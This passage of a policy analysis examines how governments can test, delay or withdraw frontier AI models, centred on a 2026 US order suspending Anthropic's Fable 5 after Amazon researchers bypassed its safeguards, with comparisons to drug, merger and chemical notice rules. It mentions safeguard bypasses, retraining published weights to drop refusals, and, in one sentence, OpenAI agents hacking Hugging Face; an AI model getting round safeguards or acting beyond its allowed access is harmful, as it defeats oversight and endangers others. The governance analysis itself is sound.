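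Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and it showed Moussouris the report. But its claim is specific enough for others to check, and the government has published no evidence against it. The public evidence favours Anthropic on the technical question. Still, Amazon's researchers had needed only two days, so an official could reasonably have worried more about what else a foreign intelligence service might find than about this particular bypass.

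The figure of "hundreds of millions" probably includes everyone with access to Fable 5. Few of them could have come to depend on it in three days.

### Customers and Congress

On June 14, a group of security executives published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. By the time SC Media reported on it, 126 people had signed, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Google. The signers argued that defenders needed the best models to find and repair flaws before attackers found them, and that Fable 5 was not uniquely good at this work. Zack Korman, who co-founded a security start-up, replied that these two claims contradicted each other.

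Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes an anonymous lawyer who asked why any developer would volunteer for government testing if a disputed result could shut down its product. This is a serious concern for safety institutes, because they depend on developers' cooperation. Investors worried because the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI are based on selling their best models worldwide, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026).

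Foreign politicians saw how much their countries relied on American companies. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such a service can unplug it. In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Théodore Christakis thought the order might have been legitimate or disproportionate, but he saw no deliberate attempt to cut Europe off.

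The order also had defenders, including Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, who wrote that some things mattered more than a company's revenue or pre-IPO valuation. Brad Carson, who runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation, took a middle position in Defense One's *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*. He wanted the government to be able to block a dangerous model in extraordinary situations, but under clear rules that apply to every company. Anthropic has said much the same, and Amodei had called for such a power only days before the order.

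CyberScoop reported that the first reactions in Congress were sceptical and cautious. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, set out in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what tests the order was based on, whether other models had the same abilities, and who would decide when Fable 5 could return.

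Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, answered some of these questions at a hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he denied acting because of a phone call and said the government had assessed the risks itself. When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also said other departments had not formally reviewed the order, because the law did not require it.

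In an August letter to the administration, five Democratic senators complained that it had been too passive when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and had overstepped with Fable 5. They argued that even a justified intervention could do harm if the standards behind it were "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable" (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026).

### Was the order lawful?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. The Commerce Department often sends these letters to stop shipments of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found no precedent for one that covered every foreign national in the world. The main rule Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries,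 so it is hard to see how it justified cutting off a hospital in Britain.

Legal scholars also disagreed about whether using Fable 5 involves an export at all. American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who sends Fable 5 a prompt receives only an answer, not the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government's best reply may be that a foreign laboratory could train its own model on thousands of Fable 5's answers, and so acquire some of the technology indirectly.

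In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal framework plausible on its face but doubted that it covered ordinary use of the model. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground".

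Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23, arguing that no statute gave the government this power. The department lifted the controls a week later. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), published in late July, still described the legal question as unsettled. The doubts made little practical difference in June, because Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties and Anthropic complied within five hours.

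### What changed before the models returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which makes the product somewhat less useful to customers.

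According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If this is accurate, the Commerce Department's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the department's order.

Anthropic also agreed to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, to report serious bypasses quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of a bypass. The scale would measure how much ability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first measure, according to Anthropic's account of the evidence.

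DW reported that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a return to the earlier status quo. Fable 5 became available again worldwide, although Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the original concern about foreign users.

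### Did it matter that Fable 5 was new?

The episode shows that a government can act after a model's release. Officials got Fable 5 taken down about a day after Amazon's warning, even though Anthropic was worth nearly a trillion dollars and had a huge number of customers. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. Officials forced a developer to act on a late finding, which neither AISI nor CAISI can do alone.

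But the government may have found this much easier because Fable 5 was only three days old. Most customers could go back to the model they had used the week before, and businesses had barely begun to build products on the new one. Legion is a partial exception, since it told the court that losing access was eroding its viability as a business. Legion had a legal interest in saying so, but its claim suggests that at least some customers come to rely on a new model very quickly.

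Pressure to reverse the decision built up within days, even though the model was so new. It came mostly from security professionals, businesses and legislators, who are fewer than ordinary users but better organised. A government that suspended a year-old model would presumably face pressure from these groups and from many ordinary users.

It is harder to say whether this pressure brought Fable 5 back. The order in which the models returned is some evidence that security concerns mattered more. Mythos 5 was the more dangerous model, but it came back first, to organisations that officials had approved. Fable 5 had far more users but had to wait until Anthropic had a new classifier. If officials had mainly wanted to satisfy the public, they would probably have restored Fable 5 first. But many of the loudest critics were security specialists, so returning Mythos 5 to defenders also answered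 some of their complaints.

A quick settlement doesn't show that the government gave way, because Anthropic was under pressure too. It had recently filed to go public, and investors would not want shares in a company whose best product the government might withdraw.

The finding arrived two days after release, and *T* was evidently longer than that, at least for a temporary suspension. The case can't show how much longer, or what the government would have done about a popular model from a company it liked better. The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and officials said they had no plans to restrict rival products. Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes.

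### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Italy suspended ChatGPT four months after its launch. On March 31, 2023, its data protection authority announced that OpenAI must stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. A bug had recently exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. The authority also objected that OpenAI had shown no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users within a day.

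Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called the decision disproportionate. Many Italians got around the ban. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that interest in tools for evading internet blocks rose sharply after it began. They first estimated that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, but their later study of a larger group found mixed effects, including gains for less experienced programmers.

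In mid-April the authority published a list of conditions and gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet most of them. ChatGPT returned on April 28. OpenAI had added clearer privacy information, a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training, and a question about the user's age. The authority gave the company more time to build a proper age-verification system.

Italy could therefore still suspend ChatGPT after four months of rapid growth. But the suspension lasted only four weeks, affected one country, and ended once OpenAI had made fairly modest changes. In this respect it was much like the American order. The main difference was that Italian officials used an existing power under European privacy law and told OpenAI publicly what it had to do, while Anthropic had to negotiate its return in private.

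People also used ChatGPT much less at work in 2023 than they do now, so the Italian case is weak evidence that a government could suspend it as easily today.

### Makena and accelerated drug approval

Removing a product permanently can take far longer, even for a regulator with strong legal powers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found this with Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth.

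The FDA approved Makena in February 2011 through accelerated approval, which lets patients with a serious condition have a drug early, on evidence that it will probably help them. A trial of Makena had found fewer births before 37 weeks of pregnancy. The manufacturer then had to confirm in a larger trial that the drug benefited babies.

Results from the larger trial, with about 1,700 women, came out in 2019 and showed that Makena had not significantly reduced either early births or serious complications in newborns. That October the FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 7 to recommend withdrawing it. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal a year later, and the company asked for a hearing. At the hearing, in October 2022, the advisers voted 14 to 1 against the drug. The FDA withdrew its approval in April 2023, four years after the trial results and twelve years after the drug went on sale.

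Some of this delay came from the company's legal right to contest the decision. Some doctors and patient groups also wanted to keep Makena available for women at high risk, and no other approved drug did the same job. The FDA had less reason to hurry than it would with a dangerous drug, because the main objection to Makena was that it did not work. But patients still received injections, with their side effects, for years after the best evidence suggested the drug was ineffective.

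The contrast with Fable 5 shows that fairer rules for withdrawing AI models could make withdrawals slower. The American government could act in hours partly because Anthropic had no right to a hearing first. If Congress gave developers the same protection as drug companies, a dangerous model might stay on the market while its developer contested the withdrawal.

Drug law offers one way round this problem. The health secretary can suspend a drug immediately if it is an imminent hazard, and hold the hearing afterwards. In 1977 a secretary used this power to suspend phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. Rasser proposes something similar for AI. An independent agency would check an urgent claim of danger within 72 hours and could then impose a temporary restriction, which would lapse unless the agency confirmed the danger in writing within 30 days.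 For a narrow bypass of a model's safeguards, the agency might require only a patch and closer monitoring, so Fable 5 might have stayed online under such a system.

In December 2022, Congress responded to cases like Makena by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval and by simplifying the procedure for withdrawing a drug that fails. It meant both changes to settle the terms of withdrawal before patients and doctors came to depend on the drug.

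### Why nobody can recall published weights

All of these powers work only if someone still controls the product. Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 because every prompt went to its own servers. When people run downloaded weights on their own machines, the developer can't shut the model off and usually doesn't know who has a copy.

It can't repair those copies either. Anthropic's new classifier runs alongside Fable 5 on the company's servers. If Fable 5 had been downloadable, people could have run it without the classifier. Developers can also train a model itself to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with the weights can retrain it to comply, often with a small set of examples and little computing power. A later, safer version would protect only the people who chose to install it.

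Model weights are hard to recover once they leak. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in late February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the files on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove material that helped people obtain them, but copies continued to circulate. Limiting a release to a small, carefully chosen group offers little protection if each recipient gets the weights.

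In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores. But the company had already published the weights of its R1 model. An Italian who ran R1 on their own computer sent no data to DeepSeek, so the order did not apply.

Governments can still make a published model harder to use by ordering websites to stop hosting the files and forbidding cloud companies to run them. This would affect many people, because few individuals own the expensive computers that the largest models need. It would do much less to stop a foreign government or a well-funded criminal group. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue more generally that the United States can't stop the spread of advanced AI through export controls.

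Restricting only the models a government can reach may also push customers towards the ones it can't. According to CyberScoop, the senators who criticised the Fable 5 order warned that unpredictable American policy gave companies a reason to adopt Chinese models with published weights. One such model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, was among those that reproduced Fable 5's exploit demonstration in Anthropic's tests. Even if American officials had considered that ability dangerous in any model, they could have switched off Fable 5 but not the copies of Kimi K2.7 already downloaded.

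## What would a mandatory notice period change?

A notice period of 20 business days would give evaluators about four times as long with a new model as they usually get, but only if the developer had to hand over the model at the start of the period and wait until the end to release it. No AI rule in the United States or the EU requires both.

### The parts of a notice rule

A notice rule has to specify when the notice period begins. If it begins when the developer files a form, an institute could spend half the period waiting for access to the model. If it begins when the developer hands over the model, the developer has a reason to supply an early checkpoint and keep improving it. The rule therefore also has to specify how much the model may change before the period restarts. Restarting it after every change would punish developers for fixing flaws that testers had found, so adding a few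 days for retesting might be fairer.

The effect of a notice period also depends on which release it must precede. If it only has to precede general release, developers can give selected customers the model earlier. Requiring notice before the first customer gets access would prevent this, but would still not cover internal use.

The notice period can be a minimum, which protects the evaluators, or a maximum, which protects the developer. Neither has much effect without a standstill on release, because a developer could give notice and release the model the next day.

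Someone may also need the power to pause the notice period. Otherwise, a developer can use up the period by answering questions slowly. But if the authority can pause it without limit, officials can delay a release for as long as they keep asking new questions.

If the authority does not respond by the end of the notice period, the law can treat its silence as either permission or refusal. An understaffed institute would let untested models through under the first rule and block harmless ones under the second.

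The law also has to specify what the authority may do when an evaluation finds a problem. The authority might publish advice, require a safeguard, ask a court to block the release, or block it directly. Even an authority that can only give advice would gain something from a required wait before release, because developers fix flaws more readily before a launch than after one.

### Executive Order 14409

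President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to design a voluntary framework for covered frontier models, which are models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify.

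Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to such a model for "up to 30 days" before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that gave the government two days would still meet the terms. Summaries often make the offer sound firmer than this. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a window of 30 days.

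The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come earlier than the public release that news reports tended to cite. The government could keep testing while those partners used the model, but the order doesn't specify how long that stage should last.

Section 3(c) rules out using the order to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order therefore imposes no waiting period and gives the government no power to refuse a release, and a lack of official response has no legal effect. It also sets no penalty for companies that stay out. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that these companies may still find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

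Even voluntary notice is awkward because the threshold is classified. A developer may not know in advance whether its model is covered, as the law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out, so it has to ask the government. The agencies finished the framework in August, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that they had not published it.

The Congressional Research Service identified three ways the arrangement could fail: developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the risks. A mandatory minimum notice period would address non-participation and help with short reviews, but it would not broaden the criteria. Models that are dangerous for reasons other than hacking would still fall outside the order. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) noted that the order also gives CAISI no role.

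### How 90 days became 30

The White House had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on May 21. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had contacted Trump to argue against the order because he feared that a voluntary review would turn into compulsory licensing, slow American developers and help China. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it".

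The abandoned draft soon leaked, and Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed it in full. The draft offered access for "up to 90 days" but was otherwise very close to the final order, with the same voluntary framework and an identical clause against licensing. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reported that the earlier version "would have required" access 90 days ahead, but the leaked text did not require any access.

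Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, revived the order with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. AI companies had objected to 90 days, but executives at several of the largest told officials that their models were becoming more powerful and that the White House could not put off an order forever. Officials worked through the following weekend and met on Monday, June 1, with Sacks on the phone. Trump approved the 30-day version that night because he thought enough of the industry supported it, WIRED's sources said.

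A source told Axios that Sacks had secured both the shorter notice period and the voluntary framework, while others wanted a mandatory one (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). The May draft was already voluntary, so he must have won that point earlier or defended it against a late challenge. The visible change in those 12 days was to the length of the notice period.

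The cut from 90 days to 30 probably weakened the order much less than the words "up to" and "voluntary", both of which were in the draft that Trump refused to sign. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 business days, slightly more than the EU code's 20, so a developer that used the full period would give testers a reasonable amount of time.

### The European Union

The EU has a mandatory notice rule, but it is not tied to release. The AI Act's *Article 52* (European Commission, text as amended to July 2026) requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold for "systemic risk", or of learning that it will. The Act presumes a model meets the threshold once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

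This notification period can start before training ends, because developers book computing power well in advance and so often know by then that a model will meet the threshold, according to a recital to the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. If a developer starts a large training run in January and releases the model in September, the Commission could have most of a year's notice. But the notification only has to show that the model meets the threshold. It doesn't give the Commission a copy to test, and Article 52 doesn't stop the developer from releasing the model the next day.

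The 20 business days come from the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. It requires signatories to give evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and offers "at least 20 business days" as an example of what suits most risks and methods. The time is for the developer's own testers and the outside evaluators it chooses, not for a government.

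The code does require signatories to finish a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, so a company that follows the 20-day example has to wait for its own testers. The company then decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable. It must give the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the day of release, but the office may let a company acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it first sends an interim version. Officials could therefore receive some of the test results three weeks after the model's release.

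OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code. Since August 2025, when the Act's duties for these models began, evaluators have had ten business days or fewer in eight of the nine outside evaluations of the two companies' models whose length is known. This suggests that recommending a number of days has had little effect on how long outsiders get. It doesn't prove a breach, because 20 days is only an example and the developers' own teams had longer.

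The Commission's powers to enforce these rules began on August 2, 2026. They include demanding information, getting access to a model and ordering a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. As of December 2026, the EU therefore has early notice and strong powers after release, but it doesn't require developers to wait between giving notice and releasing a model.

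### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Large developers must publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model, so the report need not give any advance notice. It must summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and describe any role outside evaluators played. Developers must also tell the state's emergency services office about serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

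SB 53 does give the government some information before release. Large developers must send the emergency office a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries could alert officials to a dangerous model before any customer has it, although the law gives the office no power to hold the model back.

In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53's approach as trusting companies to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, while giving public bodies ways to check it. They see the law as a first step that will generate evidence for later laws. They also expect that, before allowing a model's deployment, many governments will want confidence that its developers have tested it properly, which SB 53 doesn't offer.

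New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set no notice period. The developer would have judged the risk, and the state could have sued afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law, and the rewritten act dropped the ban. It requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

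None of these measures imposes a standstill. China comes closer, because a company there generally has to pass a security assessment and register a chatbot with the authorities before offering it to the public. But these checks focus on political content, and other countries can learn little from them about how to organise a test for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The table compares the Western AI rules with two older American notice rules, for mergers and new chemicals.

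| Rule | What starts the clock | Length | Must the company wait? | If the authority stays silent | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The developer offers access | At most 30 days | No | Developer may release | Nothing under the order |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | The model meets the threshold, or the developer learns it will | Notice due within 2 weeks | No | Developer may release | Demand access or a recall |
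| EU code of practice | Evaluators start work | 20 business days, as an example | Only for its own risk assessment | Developer may release | Same powers as under the Act |
| California SB 53 | No clock | Report due by release | No | Developer may release | Seek fines for reporting failures |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No clock | None before release | No | Developer may release | Seek fines for reporting failures |
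| US merger review | Companies file complete forms | 30 days, extendable | Yes | Companies may merge | Sue to block the merger |
| US new-chemical review | Company files a complete notice | 90 days, extendable to 180 | Yes | Company must keep waiting | Restrict or ban the chemical |

### Merger review

American merger regulators once had the same problem with late findings that AI evaluators have now. The government could challenge a merger but often learned of it too late to prevent it, and separating two companies that had combined staff and equipment was slow. In 1957 it sued over El Paso Natural Gas's purchase of a rival pipeline company, but El Paso kept the company until 1974.

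The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger to notify the government and wait, normally 30 days. Officials can end the wait early if they see no problem. If they need more information, they issue a "second request", which stops the companies from merging until 30 days after they supply the information. If officials do nothing, the companies may go ahead, though the government can still sue later. The government must persuade a court to block a merger. Companies that merge too soon risk fines of more than $50,000 a day.

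In a typical year, officials issue a second request for more information on only about 2% of the mergers companies report to them. The rest wait a month or less, while a second request can lead to an investigation that takes most of a year. An AI rule could similarly set a short wait for every major model and a longer one for the few that produce a worrying result.

Some evidence also suggests that notice changes what companies do. In 2001 Congress raised the size above which companies had to notify the government of a merger, which exempted thousands of smaller deals. The economist Thomas Wollmann found in *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) that investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors of that size increased. Mergers that harmed competition were still illegal, but companies apparently became bolder because investigations had become unlikely.

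Officials reviewing a merger mainly read documents and interview people, but a safety institute has to run experiments. A merger also happens once, while developers keep changing a model after its release. A notice rule for AI would need something like SB 53's category of "substantially modified" models, or each small update would bring another month's wait.

### New chemicals

A company that wants to make a new chemical in the United States must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days beforehand. The agency can extend the review to 180 days. Until 2016, the company could start production if the agency had not acted by the deadline, much as in merger review.

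Congress reversed this in 2016. The EPA must now decide whether each new chemical is likely to present an unreasonable risk, and the company can't start until it does. If the agency misses its 90-day deadline, it has to refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2023 that the EPA usually missed the deadline.

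The old chemical rule let chemicals onto the market that nobody had examined closely, and the new one created a queue. The merger rule seems the better guide for an AI model that stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can still patch or withdraw a model that gets through by mistake. The case for the new chemical rule is stronger when a model's weights are published, because no one can recall them. A month's wait may be reasonable for the most capable of these models if it allows them to be examined properly.

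### What deadlines do to reviewers

A deadline protects developers from indefinite delay, but it can also make reviewers careless. The best evidence comes from drug regulation. Before 1992, the FDA often took more than two years to review a drug. That year Congress let the agency charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its decisions.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals had begun to bunch in the weeks just before review deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. The withdrawal figure is very uncertain because few drugs are withdrawn, and its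 margin of error runs from 1.3 to 27.8.

Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple (2008), all FDA staff, challenged these results in the same journal. They argued that the researchers had misclassified some drugs, and that the differences were no longer statistically significant when calculated from the agency's own records. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected their data and maintained that the pattern held. A 2012 study by Carpenter and other co-authors, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, again linked approvals just before a deadline with more safety problems.

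The difficulty of the drugs, rather than rushed reviews, might explain the pattern. A drug with confusing evidence takes longer to review, so more of the difficult cases will reach the last weeks, and these drugs may cause more problems however carefully anyone reviews them. Later work makes rushing more plausible. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that approvals in several countries surge in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays, and that drugs approved at those times have more reported side effects. There is no obvious reason why difficult drugs would be concentrated at those times.

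An AI institute with a 20-day limit would face the same temptation on day 19, with far less evidence than the FDA gets from years of clinical trials. It should therefore be able to extend the period once, for a stated reason, as merger officials can. It should also be able to say that it reached no conclusion, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4.6, because a reviewer who can only approve or refuse has a reason to overstate their certainty.

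### What would the wait cost?

Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the May draft but accepted that a 90-day wait would be "a real cost in a fast-moving race". The cost depends on how much of the wait overlaps with work the developer would do anyway. Suppose the notice period lasts *N* days, and the developer would normally take *L* days to get from a nearly final model to release. The added delay is then:

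max(0, N - L)

If a developer normally takes two weeks for final tests and launch preparations, a four-week notice period would delay the model by two weeks, and a 90-day period would delay it by about 11. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before the model's release, so a four-week notice period might not have delayed it at all.

A fixed notice period would also delay each model without making releases less frequent. If a developer releases a model every two months and each has to wait an extra two weeks, customers still get one every two months. They would mostly notice the delay once, when the rule began. Security engineers who need a new model to fix flaws would lose the most. Giving them access during the notice period would reduce that loss, with some risk of a leak.

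A mandatory notice period could also be fairer to developers than a voluntary one. Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that under a voluntary scheme, a company that takes part releases its model later than a competitor that doesn't. If everyone has to wait, no American company falls behind another by giving testers enough time.

A notice period would be harder to apply to foreign competitors. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that American limits on releases could help Chinese companies develop competing models and sell them abroad. A country can make foreign developers wait before selling to its residents, just as the EU already applies its rules for new models to American companies. But an American rule can't delay a Chinese company's sales in Brazil or stop anyone from downloading weights published in China.

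This disadvantage depends on the length of the wait. A developer can keep using its new model for research during a notice period, so the rule delays its sales more than its progress. Two weeks would seldom be enough for a foreign customer to change suppliers, though three months might be. The disadvantage is therefore a good argument against the 90-day draft but a much weaker one against 20 business days. WIRED reported that Bessent hoped to discuss a similar framework with China. Such an agreement would remove some of the disadvantage.

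### Small companies

A month without revenue hurts a start-up more than it hurts Google, and a small company has fewer lawyers to prepare a filing. Most existing rules address this by exempting smaller firms or requiring less of them. SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, merger law exempts deals below a certain value, and the EU's code lets small companies submit less detailed reports.

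Wollmann's findings show the danger of an exemption based on size. A small company can build a dangerous model, particularly if it starts from weights someone else has published. A threshold based on what the model can do would fit the risk better, but the developer has to test the model to know whether it exceeds it.

An unclear rule may be worse for small companies than a strict one. When the White House prepared to brief the largest developers on its framework in August, Semafor wrote that companies outside the meeting could face a complicated choice about whether to take part. A public threshold and a standard form would burden them less than having to guess what officials want.

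### Would institutes have enough staff?

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, noted that developers had recently released six models in three months, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein. At that rate, an institute would have six models under review at any time with a 90-day notice period, and two with a 30-day period. A longer period gives testers more time with each model but divides their attention among more models, so the extra time helps less than it seems to unless the institute also grows.

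With a budget of $10 million a year, CAISI would struggle even with two. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained that the government had done "no hiring of experts that you need to do this work", according to PYMNTS, which cited Politico. Money alone would not solve this quickly, because these experts can earn far more at the companies they would be testing.

Fees from developers would help fund CAISI. Companies pay up to about $2 million to file for merger review, and more than $4 million for the FDA to review a typical new drug. If developers paid $1 million for each major model and released 24 a year, as Chilson's figure implies, the fees would bring in more than twice CAISI's budget. An institute that depends on fees may become too eager to please the companies that pay them, a criticism the FDA has faced since 1992. Congress could reduce this risk by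 making the fee the same whatever the institute concludes and letting the institute keep it even when a developer withdraws the model.

An institute could also run first tests on every model and then examine closely only the few whose results look worrying, as merger officials do with deals. It would sometimes choose the wrong models, but it would base the choice on results from all of them.

### Can notice become political licensing?

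Officials who can delay a product can also use delays to reward friends and punish critics. This worry has some basis in recent events. On June 26, 2026, two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a wide release.

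No law required OpenAI to wait. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and would not have felt free to refuse. The center, a left-leaning think tank, imagines a president who delays one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested. By late June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had similarly called the order a licensing regime in practice.

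These events count against informal pressure more than against a statutory notice period. OpenAI waited about two weeks with no published test to pass, no deadline for the government's answer and no obvious way to appeal. Under a merger-style law, the developer would know which tests applied, could release the model when the period ended, and could appeal to a judge if officials wanted more time. The Center for American Progress itself wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review.

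The United States would need a new law, or clear authority under an existing one, to make developers wait before releasing a model. Just Security predicted that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit scheme that lacked such authority. Congress has considered bills that would require testing before release, including H.R. 6356, but the Congressional Research Service still listed them as proposals in July.

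Developers might also argue that a standstill violates the First Amendment, because American courts distrust rules that require people to get official permission before they speak. Courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. If it does, the rule's design would matter a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor may hold back a film only briefly, must go to court to ban it, and must get a prompt decision. A short standstill that ends automatically unless the government persuades a judge would come much closer to meeting those conditions than an open-ended licensing requirement.

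A mandatory notice period would give a developer a date on which the law allowed it to release its model, which OpenAI did not have in June. Officials who wanted more time would have to explain why. Even a well-drafted law can't stop a president from calling a chief executive to ask for a delay, and a developer that depends on government contracts or fears export controls may agree to wait long after its legal duty has ended.

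## Does staged access buy time for evaluation?

Staged access can give evaluators more time without making every customer wait. In 2026 it added 13 days for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it kept models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos away from the public for nine weeks. Evaluators made good use of much of that time. But neither developer published a test that its model had to pass before the public could use it, so the extra time did not ensure that the developers used evidence to decide when to end the stage.

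### How a staged release works

The developer first chooses who gets the model. It may pick the customers who need it most, such as the maintainers of widely used software, or the ones it trusts. It also sets terms, which can cover what customers may do with the model, how they must protect their access and what they pay. As long as the developer keeps the model on its own servers, it can see where the safeguards block too much or too little, and it can cut off anyone who misuses the model. It then has to decide whether to admit more people after a particular result or on a set date.

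Staged access splits the evaluation window, *W*, into the time before the first customers get the model and the time from then until everyone else does. A finding made in the second period comes too late for the first customers but before the public has access.

OpenAI made staged access well known in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It worried that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse, so it published the smallest of four versions in February, larger ones in May and August, and the largest in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI did in those nine months. Four outside research groups studied the model, after long negotiations over the legal terms. One of them, Middlebury's terrorism centre, looked at how extremists might use it. OpenAI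 also watched online forums, where it found people discussing misuse but no sign that they could carry it out. It acknowledged that it could not see what state-backed groups were doing.

The delay was of limited use, because students at two universities built their own copies of GPT-2 and one group published a similar model. By November OpenAI accepted that holding back the largest version would not stop a determined person from reproducing it. OpenAI also could not reverse any stage of the release, because it was publishing the model's weights.

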